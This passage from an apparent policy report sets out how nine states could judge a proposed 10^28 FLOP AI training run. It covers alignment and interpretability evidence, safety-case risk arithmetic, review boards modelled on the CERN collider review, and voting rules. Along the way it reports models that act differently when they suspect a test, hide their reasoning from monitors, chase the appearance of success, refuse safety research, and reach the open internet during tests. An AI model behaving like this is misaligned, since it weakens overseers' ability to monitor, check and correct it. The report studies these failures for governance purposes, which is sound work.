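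The direct approach was to train the model to behave well in situations like those in the tests. This reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. The nine should therefore ask which tests the developers trained against and give the results of those tests very little weight.

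Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging account for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because the first describes the best methods from a long search and the second describes what often happens. Together they suggest that developers have to demonstrate each time that training has generalized, which they can't do for a model they haven't trained.

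Repeating the same alignment training may not produce the same values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training after training them on different documents about the values they were supposed to have, and the models adopted different values. The researchers chose those documents deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often this happens by accident. But the successor's earlier training would differ from the present model's in many ways, and any of these differences might affect the values it adopts.

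A small fault in the training data that did little harm to the present model could do more harm to a more capable successor. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who directs the research organisation TruthfulAI, described how training an aligned model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. Stronger models are more vulnerable to this than weaker ones.

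The most direct evidence about larger models is more hopeful. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This size difference is relevant because developers commonly split extra compute about evenly between a larger model and more data, so a tenfold increase in compute makes a model only about three times larger. However, the models were small, and the agents worked on failures that public benchmarks already measure, whereas no such benchmark exists for whether a model is successfully hiding its aims.

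People who study these systems closely disagree even about the present ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, 2025), written before the incidents of 2026, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considered most current models pretty well aligned but was very worried about future ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes most of the trouble to training that rewards models for appearing to succeed at tasks that are hard to check, and finds that character training doesn't fix it in practice. If Redwood's diagnosis is right, the problem will matter most in the alignment research the nine would want from the successor, because much of that research is hard to check.

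### Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could in principle reduce the reliance on behavioural evidence. If researchers knew how a model's aims formed during training, they might be able to predict the aims of the next one. But two leading teams have moved away from seeking such a full understanding. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team has turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular problems and measuring the results. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Neither team has shown that full understanding is impossible, but the nine shouldn't expect to have it when the developers apply.

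The practical work is already useful. It can reveal test awareness that a model's output doesn't mention, and it helps investigators work out what was happening inside a model when it misbehaved. In an experiment described in Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed some of the model's internal signs of test awareness, and misbehaviour rose somewhat. An experiment like that gives the nine an estimate of how much test scores overstate a model's good behaviour, which is more useful than only detecting test awareness.

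Such tools are becoming more necessary because models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has reported that its own overseers are less able to monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated.

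The nine's developers would have to predict how well their safeguards will work on the next model, as well as how that model will behave. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of the present model's planted sabotage may catch much less of the successor's. Readings of a model's internals have the same limitation, since researchers can take them only from a model that exists. Readings from the successor could be very valuable early in its training, but the nine have to approve the start of the run without them.

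### When the argument itself is wrong

Suppose the developers nevertheless produce a careful argument that the risk is only one in a billion. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg warned, the calculation behind such a figure may itself be flawed. Allowing for that, the full risk is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the danger would then be 1 per cent, that possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the figure the developers calculated. Even if they refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total risk would hardly change.

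Even excellent scientists sometimes make arguments that fail. The Los Alamos physicists were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but in 1954 the laboratory's designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. Their arithmetic may have been perfect, but they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

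A 1 in 1,000 chance of error would be remarkably low for an argument about the successor's alignment. The table shows the lowest risk the nine could assume for other chances of error.

| Chance that the argument is wrong | Risk if the danger is then 1% | Risk if the danger is then 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

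The developers want to claim a risk below 1 in 1,000 for training up to the first checkpoint. A 1 in 10 chance that they are wrong, combined with a 1 per cent risk if they are, already puts the total at 1 in 1,000, even if there is no risk when they are right.

This reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though every argument might be wrong, because the danger that remains when an argument fails is usually tiny. A footbridge can't destroy the world, even if an engineer's proof of that contains a mistake. The disagreement is over how dangerous the successor would be if nobody had a good argument for its safety. MIRI would put that danger very high and many developers would put it low, and present evidence can't settle which of them is right.

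The nine can still reduce the total by using outside critics, who can lower the chance that a flaw survives, and containment, which can lower the danger if one does. Containment is probably the better option at this stage because it doesn't depend on judging the model's aims.

### Claims the nine could defend now

The nine could already defend a modest claim about the present model, such as that it sabotages work in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases of certain kinds, provided they also report how often the model suspected it was being tested. They could also defend a claim that a particular method reduces a measurable failure in larger models, because Chen and colleagues have evidence of this. A finding that the present model is misaligned in some respect needs much less evidence, since a few clear failures may be enough.

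Today's evidence can also support claims about containment, because inspectors can check cables, access rights and shutdown procedures before the run begins. They have to check because a safety case that merely states that the system is offline may be wrong. All four incidents in Anthropic's review happened after testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

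Forecasts of the next model's abilities are defensible when the increase in compute is small and the margin for error is wide. It is much safer to predict that a model trained with twice the compute will stay well below the level at which it could escape than to predict the same for ten times the compute. Even the forecast for twice the compute needs to be tested soon after training starts, in case it is wrong.

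On present evidence, the nine could not defend a claim that the successor will pursue what its overseers intend when it believes nobody is watching, or that its alignment training will carry over to work no earlier model has done. Nor could they defend a risk estimate as low as 1 in 100,000 for any plan that depends on the successor's good intentions. If the developers' case for the run at 10^28 FLOP needs any of these claims, the nine should refuse it. A case that assumes the successor may be hostile and relies on containment could still succeed, but only if the forecast of the successor's abilities leaves enough room for error.

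## Independent technical review boards

Someone has to judge whether the evidence supports the claims in the developers' case for the run at 10^28 FLOP. The developers want the run to go ahead, and few of the nine states' delegates could follow the argument unaided. The usual solution is a review board, which can be independent of the developers in one respect and still depend on them in another.

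### Four kinds of independence

A review board's independence depends partly on who chooses its members and who can dismiss them. A project director who picks the board will seldom pick anyone likely to refuse approval. Independence also depends on who pays for the board's staff and computers, since whoever pays can cut the budget. To have independent access to information, the board must be able to examine the model, the training data and the failed tests itself, rather than rely on what the developers select. The board's power depends on whether its refusal stops the training run, only requires the developers to reply, or has no effect.

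A board with none of these is a formality, but even a properly separate adviser can fail. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case. Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that QinetiQ had approved the manufacturer's work without reading its reports.

### The Hastings-Woodhouse board and its precedents

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a civilian-led board of experts competent to assess a safety case. An act of Congress would let the board approve or refuse the training of a large model at a new compute threshold, and the use of a model inside the project for particular kinds of research. The board would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors, and could require the technical teams to report to it. A model would need a supermajority of the board to pass each checkpoint. On a board of five, a two-thirds rule would require four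 votes, so two members voting no could stop a run.

The board would rule only on technical safety, as far as possible. It could halt a model but not decide how to negotiate with a rival government afterwards. This limit should keep a few experts from gaining power over national strategy. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the line between safety and strategy is blurred, because fear of falling behind can affect how much risk a board will tolerate.

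Her board would also set the acceptable level of risk, which is hard to reconcile with that limit. Experts can estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but their expertise doesn't equip them to decide how much risk to accept on other people's behalf. The nine states should therefore set that level themselves and ask the board only whether the developers have shown that the run's risk falls below it.

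She compares her board with three American bodies, which differ in all four kinds of independence.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Committee (1945) | Secretary of War | War Department | Briefings from the bomb project's leaders | Advice only |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | President, with the Senate's consent | Congress | Legal right to enter nuclear weapons facilities | The Energy Department must respond but need not comply |
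| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | President, with the Senate's consent | Mostly the companies it regulates, through fees | Inspectors based at the plants | Binding |

The Interim Committee advised President Truman on the atomic bomb and the future of nuclear energy. The members of its scientific panel were Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer. They knew as much about the bomb as anyone, but all four held senior posts in the Manhattan Project. They were not full members of the committee, and their advice was not binding. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, officials set up the panel partly to appease scientists who were worried about using the bomb first and about an arms race. Many of the project's scientists later disagreed with the panel about using the bomb against Japan.

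The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is much better protected. The law requires its members to be respected experts in nuclear safety, the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of suitable people, and no more than three of the five members may belong to one party. The board still cannot compel the Energy Department to do anything. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting what department staff could share with the board, and Congress had to strengthen the board's access rights the following year.

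Hastings-Woodhouse considers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the closest match, because it can bind the people it oversees. It also takes money from the industry it regulates without depending on any one company's goodwill, since Congress sets the total and the companies have to pay. The nine could likewise give their board a fixed share of the project's budget for several years at a time. They would still have to protect its members from political pressure, because a government can look for lenient people to appoint.

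### How CERN judged the Large Hadron Collider

These American bodies each answer to one government. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had 20 member states in 2008, when it was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). It had to satisfy itself and those states that the collider would not destroy the Earth.

The worry began with a smaller American collider, whose laboratory asked four physicists in 1999 to review speculative disaster scenarios. One involved a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Another involved a black hole, which the physicists thought the collider was far too weak to create. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) calls the physicists' safety statements from that year substantially mistaken. By 2001, theorists had proposed that gravity might be much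 stronger at tiny distances if space has extra dimensions. In that case, the LHC might produce black holes in large numbers.

CERN commissioned its own study, published in 2003. The authors, most of them from outside CERN, accepted that black holes might form but argued that they would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. Most physicists believe in Hawking radiation, but nobody had seen a black hole emit it, and a few theorists had doubts.

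Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) made a third argument in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. They pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth, the Sun and other bodies for billions of years, sometimes with more energy than any LHC collision, and that those bodies are still there. The five physicists made up CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group, and four of them worked at CERN.

This argument had a gap for black holes. A black hole created by a cosmic ray would fly through the Earth at nearly the speed of light, but one created by two beams colliding head-on might be slow enough to stay inside it. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano filled the gap by studying white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If such black holes were dangerous, those stars would not have lasted as long as they have.

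Mangano was also one of the five members of the safety group, so he helped judge his own paper. The law professor Eric Johnson, in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), recounts that Giddings and Mangano gave their paper to the group without disclosing it to the public or other physicists in the meantime. Their argument depended on eight particular white dwarfs, and the group stated its conclusion considerably more strongly in its report than they had in their paper.

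CERN did obtain an outside review from its Scientific Policy Committee, whose members come from other institutions and advise the governing Council. Five scientists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examined the report for the committee and endorsed it. The full committee agreed, calling the result "proof" that relied "only on solid experimental facts and firmly established theory". CERN sent the first beam around the machine in September 2008.

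The physicist Adrian Kent objected to an earlier stage of this work in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, first circulated in 2000. Theorists at CERN had calculated that the chance of a strangelet disaster was below 2 in 100 million, and had found that reassuring. Kent multiplied this limit by a world population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. He estimated that the risk would have to be below about 1 in 10^15 a year to be consistent with the rules on radiation, even if future generations were ignored. He accepted that the true risk might well be zero, but argued that people generally underestimate how bad extinction would be and so accept limits that are too loose.

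Another physicist, Rainer Plaga, challenged the black hole argument shortly before the machine started. Giddings and Mangano answered some but not all of his points, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*.

The physicists reached the same conclusion in 1999, 2003 and 2008, but used a different argument each time. They may have made up their minds first and kept looking for reasons. A more charitable reading is that they had good grounds for confidence throughout and improved the argument whenever someone found a weakness, which is what reviewers should want. The last argument was the best of the three because it did not depend on an effect that nobody had observed. But it would have been more convincing if CERN had asked people with no stake in the machine to write the report as well as review it.

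Opponents also went to court. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US government, which had helped pay for the collider. A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2008 because the American share was too small to make the LHC a major federal action under environmental law. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, finding that Wagner had not shown a credible threat of harm. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in August 2008. In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a woman's complaint because she had not coherently explained how the collider would cause the disaster she feared.

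None of these courts decided whether the physics was right. CERN has legal immunity in France and Switzerland, where the collider is, and an international AI project would probably have similar protection. The nine therefore can't count on judges to correct a bad review.

### Why AI is harder to review than a collider

Cosmic rays had already caused collisions like the LHC's many times over, and astronomers could see that stars and planets had survived them. No such record exists for an AI trained with 10^28 FLOP. CERN has since raised the collider's energy several times, and the cosmic-ray argument still applies, but the nine reviewers would need new evidence for every scaling step. An AI, unlike a particle, may also behave differently when it is being tested.

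The physicists had a well-tested theory and broadly agreed on the answer, but AI experts disagree about whether the risk is negligible or very high. The verdict could therefore depend on who sits on the board.

CERN's arguments were also open to inspection once published. Kent and Plaga could find fault from the outside because they needed only the papers and a training in physics. An AI board would review secret algorithms and model weights, and its members might be the only outsiders who ever saw the evidence. The nine therefore could not rely on a board made up mostly of their own staff, as CERN could when other physicists were able to check its safety group's work.

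When CERN's last safety report appeared, the collider was nearly finished and had cost billions of Swiss francs, so a negative verdict would have been extremely expensive. An AI review board would face similar pressure, which the nine could reduce by consulting it before they pay for the chips.

### Whether qualified judges exist

Nuclear engineers broadly agree on who is an expert in reactor safety, but there is no such agreement on who is an expert in the catastrophic risks of AI. Hastings-Woodhouse cites informal polling at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which many researchers did not recognise the term "artificial general intelligence". In a survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who had tended to see the risk differently from those who had not. She concludes that publications in machine learning are a poor qualification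 for the board, and would choose members for their understanding of loss of control and serious misuse.

That is sensible, but some of those people will have studied the arguments because they were already worried, so a board chosen for its familiarity with the arguments may lean towards refusal before reading the safety case. Choosing members for general eminence instead may produce a board that does not understand the case. The nine could separate knowledge from opinion by testing candidates on old safety cases with known flaws.

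Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and from people who test complex systems for the military. These people have relevant skills, but nobody has shown how reliably they could judge a safety case.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested whether AI models could judge proposals for safety research as experts do. The study recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

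Working alone, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, researchers who reported strong confidence in a judgement agreed 68 per cent of the time with researchers who had not taken part in the same conversation. When they reported weak or medium confidence, agreement stayed near chance.

Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had rated one at least two points above the other. Other researchers picked the same proposal an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did so 60 per cent of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although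 both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

The 77 per cent figure measures agreement between experts, who could all be wrong, and it comes from pairs of proposals chosen because the difference looked clear. It may also understate what experts can do when they have time. A commenter in the forum discussion of *TASTE* worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Another pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their verdicts. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other.

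A safety case also gives a board more to check than a research proposal does. Even so, the reasons for disagreement are worrying. About 17 per cent of the disagreements came from misreading the proposal, which a conversation can fix. The largest group, 23 per cent, came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalise or how future AIs would behave. The board for the 10^28 FLOP run would have to answer much the same questions, and discussion may not settle them.

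Adding members to a board helps only if each is better than chance. Suppose nine reviewers vote on whether a case is sound and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right about 57 per cent of the time if each reviewer is right 53 per cent of the time, and more than 96 per cent of the time if each is right 77 per cent of the time. Reviewers who trained together and read the same papers will make some of the same mistakes, so a real board would be right less often than this. As with the wider pool of experts, members should reach a first verdict alone. They should also state their confidence and discuss the case in pairs before they meet as a board.

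### Experts who have worked for developers

Many of the people who know most about frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. They may own shares in those companies, have friends there or hope to return. A joint project would worsen these conflicts of interest. If the nine forbid frontier training elsewhere, the project becomes the only employer in their territory for experts who want to do such work, and a reviewer who refuses to approve a run offends that employer.

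However, working at an AI company doesn't determine what someone thinks. *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter to the US government, asking it to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders, but no chief executives. This shows that many insiders take the danger seriously. It is weaker evidence that they would refuse to approve a particular training run, because signing a general appeal is much easier than stopping former colleagues' work.

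Excluding everyone who has ever worked for a developer would deprive the board of people who know how training runs go wrong and what developers tend to leave out. The board could include a few of them on strict terms. Members would sell any shares in the project's contractors, serve one long term and agree not to work for the project for some years afterwards. If the board had nine members, no more than three of whom had worked for a developer, and needed six votes to approve a run, at least three of those votes would have to come from members who had never worked for one.

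Outside organisations have conflicts of interest too. OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned METR to evaluate models, and a campaigner whose income depends on warning about AI would find it awkward to approve anything. The nine should make every member disclose such ties, whether they favour approval or refusal.

### AI reviewers

Experts will be scarce and safety cases long, so a board will want help from AI. The evidence that AI is good enough varies by task. *TasteVal* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 did better than an expert baseline at designing experiments on tasks with measurable results. On the less measurable judgements in Baig and colleagues' benchmark, reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's estimate by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.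 Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. An AI reviewer with this bias might favour a safety case that answers each of the board's questions neatly over one that is sound, and developers would soon learn to write safety cases that exploit this.

An AI reviewer also needs to be independent. The project's present model should not review its successor, since it wrote part of the successor's training code. Models built outside the project may share its blind spots, and the ban on outside training would leave the board with fewer and older ones to choose from. An AI reviewer may also be unwilling to do the work. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by the four models they tested, but two of the models frequently refused to engage with safety research.

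The board can still use AI to look for faults. If a model flags a wrong calculation or a contradiction between two claims, a human expert can check it, and a false alarm wastes only the expert's time. The board should give a model's approval no weight, because a model that reports no flaws may have missed one or concealed it. Human members may also review less carefully once the AI has finished, so they should record their own objections before seeing the AI's.

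## Voting and veto rules among states

After the review board reports on the 10^28 FLOP run, the nine states still have to vote, unless their treaty makes the board's verdict final. A rule that makes approval difficult prevents false approvals but causes more false refusals. A rule can also give one state so many votes that the other eight have no say.

### Votes, majorities and vetoes

Some organisations give every state one vote. Others use weighted voting, in which states get more votes for larger populations, more trade or larger financial contributions. Under simple majority, a proposal passes with more than half the votes. A supermajority rule requires a larger share, and unanimity requires every member to agree. A veto lets one voter block a proposal even if all the others support it. Unanimity gives every member a veto, while in the UN Security Council only the five permanent members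 have one.

Many organisations decide by consensus, which usually means that a proposal passes if nobody formally objects, so a state with doubts can let it through without endorsing it. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt rise in the use of consensus.

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) describes a trade-off between decision costs, which are the time and bargaining needed to get enough states to agree, and exploitation costs, which fall on the states that lose a vote and have to live with the result. A higher threshold raises decision costs, because more states must agree, and lowers exploitation costs, because fewer states can lose. Posner and Sykes find every existing system unsatisfactory and attribute this mainly to the difficulty of designing a rule that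 is both efficient and fair, and less to the great powers.

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough literature review by a non-specialist, reports that after the Second World War about 45 per cent of international organisations used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting. Small organisations and those concerned with security are more likely to use unanimity, and the strictest rules usually cover money, security or treaty changes. Governments would therefore probably want a strict rule for decisions to scale AI further. The review also cites a survey in which staff of international organisations rated those that decide by consensus as worse at solving problems.

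A false approval would harm the states that voted for the unsafe run as much as those that voted against it, whereas in most votes the winners gain something at the losers' expense. The nine states therefore need a rule that protects them from shared mistakes as well as from one another.

### How often nine judges would be wrong

Suppose each of the nine studies the safety case and reaches the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, whether the run is safe or unsafe. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, and that each has one vote. If the run is unsafe, the chance that exactly *j* states vote for it is

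C(9, *j*) × 0.3^*j* × 0.7^(9 − *j*)

where C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* states out of nine. Adding up the cases with enough votes to pass gives the chance of a false approval. The same method gives the chance of a false refusal when the run is safe.

| Votes needed | False approval | False refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 (simple majority) | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 of 9 (two thirds) | 2.5% | 27% |
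| 7 of 9 | 0.4% | 54% |
| 9 of 9 (unanimity) | 0.002% | 96% |

The first row illustrates the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is more often right than wrong, a majority is right more often than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. With 25 such judges instead of nine, a simple majority would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. The effect reverses if each judge is more often wrong than right. If each were right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of the nine would be right just 27 per cent of the time.

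The best threshold depends on how much worse a false approval is than a false refusal. Suppose the run is as likely to be safe as unsafe before anyone votes. Each vote in favour then multiplies the odds that it is safe by 7/3, and each vote against divides them by 7/3.

| Votes in favour | Chance that the run is safe | Approve if a false approval is no worse than |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 2.3 false refusals |
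| 6 | 92.7% | 13 false refusals |
| 7 | 98.6% | 69 false refusals |
| 8 | 99.7% | 377 false refusals |
| 9 | 99.95% | 2,050 false refusals |

If each of the nine states is wrong 30 per cent of the time and a false approval is nine times as bad as a false refusal, approval should require six votes. If a false approval is 999 times as bad, it should require all nine. But unanimity would block so many safe runs that its expected loss would be only about 2 per cent lower than that of refusing every application without a vote. States that are wrong this often are not good enough judges for such a strict standard. If better evidence cut each state's error rate to 10 per cent, a rule of seven votes out of nine would approve about 3 in a million unsafe runs and refuse about 5 per cent of safe ones.

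The assumption of independence matters even more. If all nine rely on the same briefing, they all vote the same way, and both errors return to 30 per cent under every rule in the first table. Even a 1 in 10 chance that all nine follow the same briefing raises the rate of false approval under unanimity from 0.002 per cent to 3 per cent. Since most delegates would rely on advisers who rely on the developers, the nine would gain more from separate technical teams than from a higher threshold.

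The developers may also apply again after a refusal. If an unsafe run has a 2.5 per cent chance of approval in each vote, and the votes are independent, ten applications give it a 23 per cent chance of being approved at least once. Real judges would probably repeat some of their earlier verdicts, so the true figure would be lower. The nine should still refuse to vote again until the developers bring new evidence.

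### Voting against one's own evidence

These figures are based on the assumption that every state votes according to its own findings. In 1998, the game theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed why jurors might not vote that way. Under unanimity, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who realizes this may conclude that the others have good evidence, and vote to convict despite her own doubts. If every juror reasons this way, the jury can convict an innocent person whom several jurors privately believed innocent.

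The same could happen to the nine states. Suppose they regard a false approval as nine times as bad as a false refusal, so they want to be more than 90 per cent sure that a run is safe before approving it. Germany's advisers conclude that the run is unsafe, but Germany's vote can change the result only if the other eight states vote yes. If those eight are voting on their own findings, the evidence is eight to one in favour of safety, and the run is 99.7 per cent likely to be safe. Germany should then vote yes, against its advisers. But the other states can reason the same way, which makes their yes votes less informative.

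Under unanimity, a state with a negative finding votes yes about 36 per cent of the time in equilibrium, where no state can do better by changing its strategy. False approvals rise from 0.002 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, so the rule gives much less protection against unsafe runs. False refusals fall, but the rule still blocks 85 per cent of safe runs.

A two-thirds rule avoids this problem. Germany's vote would then decide the result only if exactly five of the other states were in favour. Counting Germany's own negative finding, there would be five findings in favour and four against. The run would be only 70 per cent likely to be safe, so Germany should follow its advisers and vote no.

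Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that, as a jury grows, false convictions and false acquittals both disappear under a supermajority rule, but false convictions persist under unanimity. Unanimity can still work in some cases. If the nine thought a false approval 999 times as bad as a false refusal, the other eight votes would not outweigh Germany's own finding, and it should vote no. Peter Coughlan showed in 2000 that unanimity also works well when jurors with similar aims can share what they know before voting. The nine could therefore protect themselves by exchanging their written findings first. Few diplomats will calculate an equilibrium, but many will be reluctant to be the only one who objects, which affects the vote in much the same way.

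### The voting clauses of "Intelsat for AGI"

In the plan that MacAskill wrote for Forethought, countries get votes according to their equity. The United States holds 52 per cent and the other eight founders hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent is for countries in good standing, meaning mainly that they have not tried to train frontier models without permission. Non-founding members can buy the last 23 per cent in stages, but companies that buy shares get no votes.

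Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States can pass them alone, and nothing can pass without it. MacAskill intends this because he thinks it makes the project more acceptable to Washington and allows quicker decisions. For major decisions, the main text requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). The treaty draft in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes.

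The omission matters a great deal. If all the equity carried votes, the United States could reach two thirds with the help of later investors, even if all eight of its founding allies objected. It might not even need that help, because the draft does not specify whether unsold shares or shares held by companies count towards the total. If only the founders' shares count, the United States has 52 votes out of 67, or 78 per cent. If countries in good standing vote too, it has 52 out of 77, which is still just over two thirds. Under the appendix's rule, the United States could then make even major decisions alone until other countries had bought enough shares, whereas under the main text's rule it would always need the support of five other founders.

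The appendix lists nine kinds of major decision, such as choosing which company builds the AI, setting limits on the values it is aligned with, and amending the treaty. Starting a training run is not on the list. Because the list begins with the word "include", a member could argue that it is not exhaustive and that a tenfold step is also a major decision. The United States could answer that anything the drafters left out needs only a simple majority.

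The responsible scaling policy provides some protection because the members must adopt it by a supermajority. The policy could require a two-thirds vote for every scaling step. But if it sets only general conditions, a simple majority could decide whether a particular run meets them, and the United States alone would hold that majority. The draft also does not say what happens if the members never agree on a policy. It could be read to mean that development cannot begin without one, or that the ordinary voting rule applies in the meantime.

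The project can also permit members to train models above 10^27 FLOP outside it, and it can move that threshold as algorithms improve. Neither power is on the list of major decisions, so both appear to need only a simple majority, which would let the United States loosen the restrictions on outside training without any ally's consent.

If one state decided alone, false approvals and false refusals would both be 30 per cent on the earlier assumptions, the same as if all nine founders had relied on one briefing. Requiring approval from the United States and at least five other founders would cut false approvals to 1.7 per cent but raise false refusals to 44 per cent. Dropping the US veto and requiring any six founders would allow slightly more false approvals, at 2.5 per cent, but far fewer false refusals, at 27 per cent. However, the United States might not join without a veto.

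The treaty's drafters could fix most of this by adding "starting a scaling step" to the list and moving the founders' requirement into the treaty. MacAskill also wants the leaders of all founding members to have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, in case the United States tries to seize the centres. An ally that lost a vote could use its switch, but that would be a desperate way to settle a disagreement about a safety case.

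The original Intelsat had a gentler check on the United States. According to Forethought's overview, for the first 60 days an important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which required some European support. After that, the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent, which could be reached without European support. This gave the Europeans time to negotiate without letting them block a decision indefinitely. The rule would work poorly for decisions to scale AI further, because a government that wanted a training run could wait out the objections.

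### What a veto can block in MIRI's draft

Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, a proposed change fails if the United States and China disagree about it in the Executive Council. Each country can also veto the technical body's decisions. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Giving either government a veto is a very cautious way to decide on proposals to scale. A training run above 10^24 FLOP is forbidden unless the technical body raises that ceiling or grants an exception, and either government can veto either decision. If each government would wrongly accept 30 per cent of unsafe increases, and they judge independently, both would accept only 9 per cent of them, compared with 30 per cent if one government decided alone.

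The same veto can also block a tighter limit, even if researchers find that models trained well below the ceiling have become dangerous. The head of the technical body can lower the ceiling at once if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and either member can block approval. A change the technical body makes by the ordinary route does not need positive approval, but either member can veto it. The body may also order a pause if a training run looks worrying, but under the draft's wording a member could veto that order, even if the run were its own.

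If the two governments judge independently and each is wrong 30 per cent of the time, there is a 51 per cent chance that at least one will oppose a tightening that is needed. With five members on the Council, the chance would be 83 per cent. The members' interests would often make this worse, since the country with the most to lose from a lower ceiling is the most likely to find the evidence unconvincing.

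Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse in 2016. If each of several well-meaning actors can do something alone, it will happen if the most optimistic of them underestimates the harm. If any one of nine states could start an unsafe run, and each independently had a 30 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead is 96 per cent. A veto usually prevents this, because it lets the most worried member block the action. But when the dangerous activity is already legal and the proposal is to stop it, a veto lets the most optimistic member block the proposal.

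A deadlock would not keep the risk constant either. If algorithms kept improving roughly threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then after five years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match one that takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. To the extent that the draft's limits on research fail to slow this trend, a government that blocks a lower ceiling allows developers to build more capable systems under the existing one each year.

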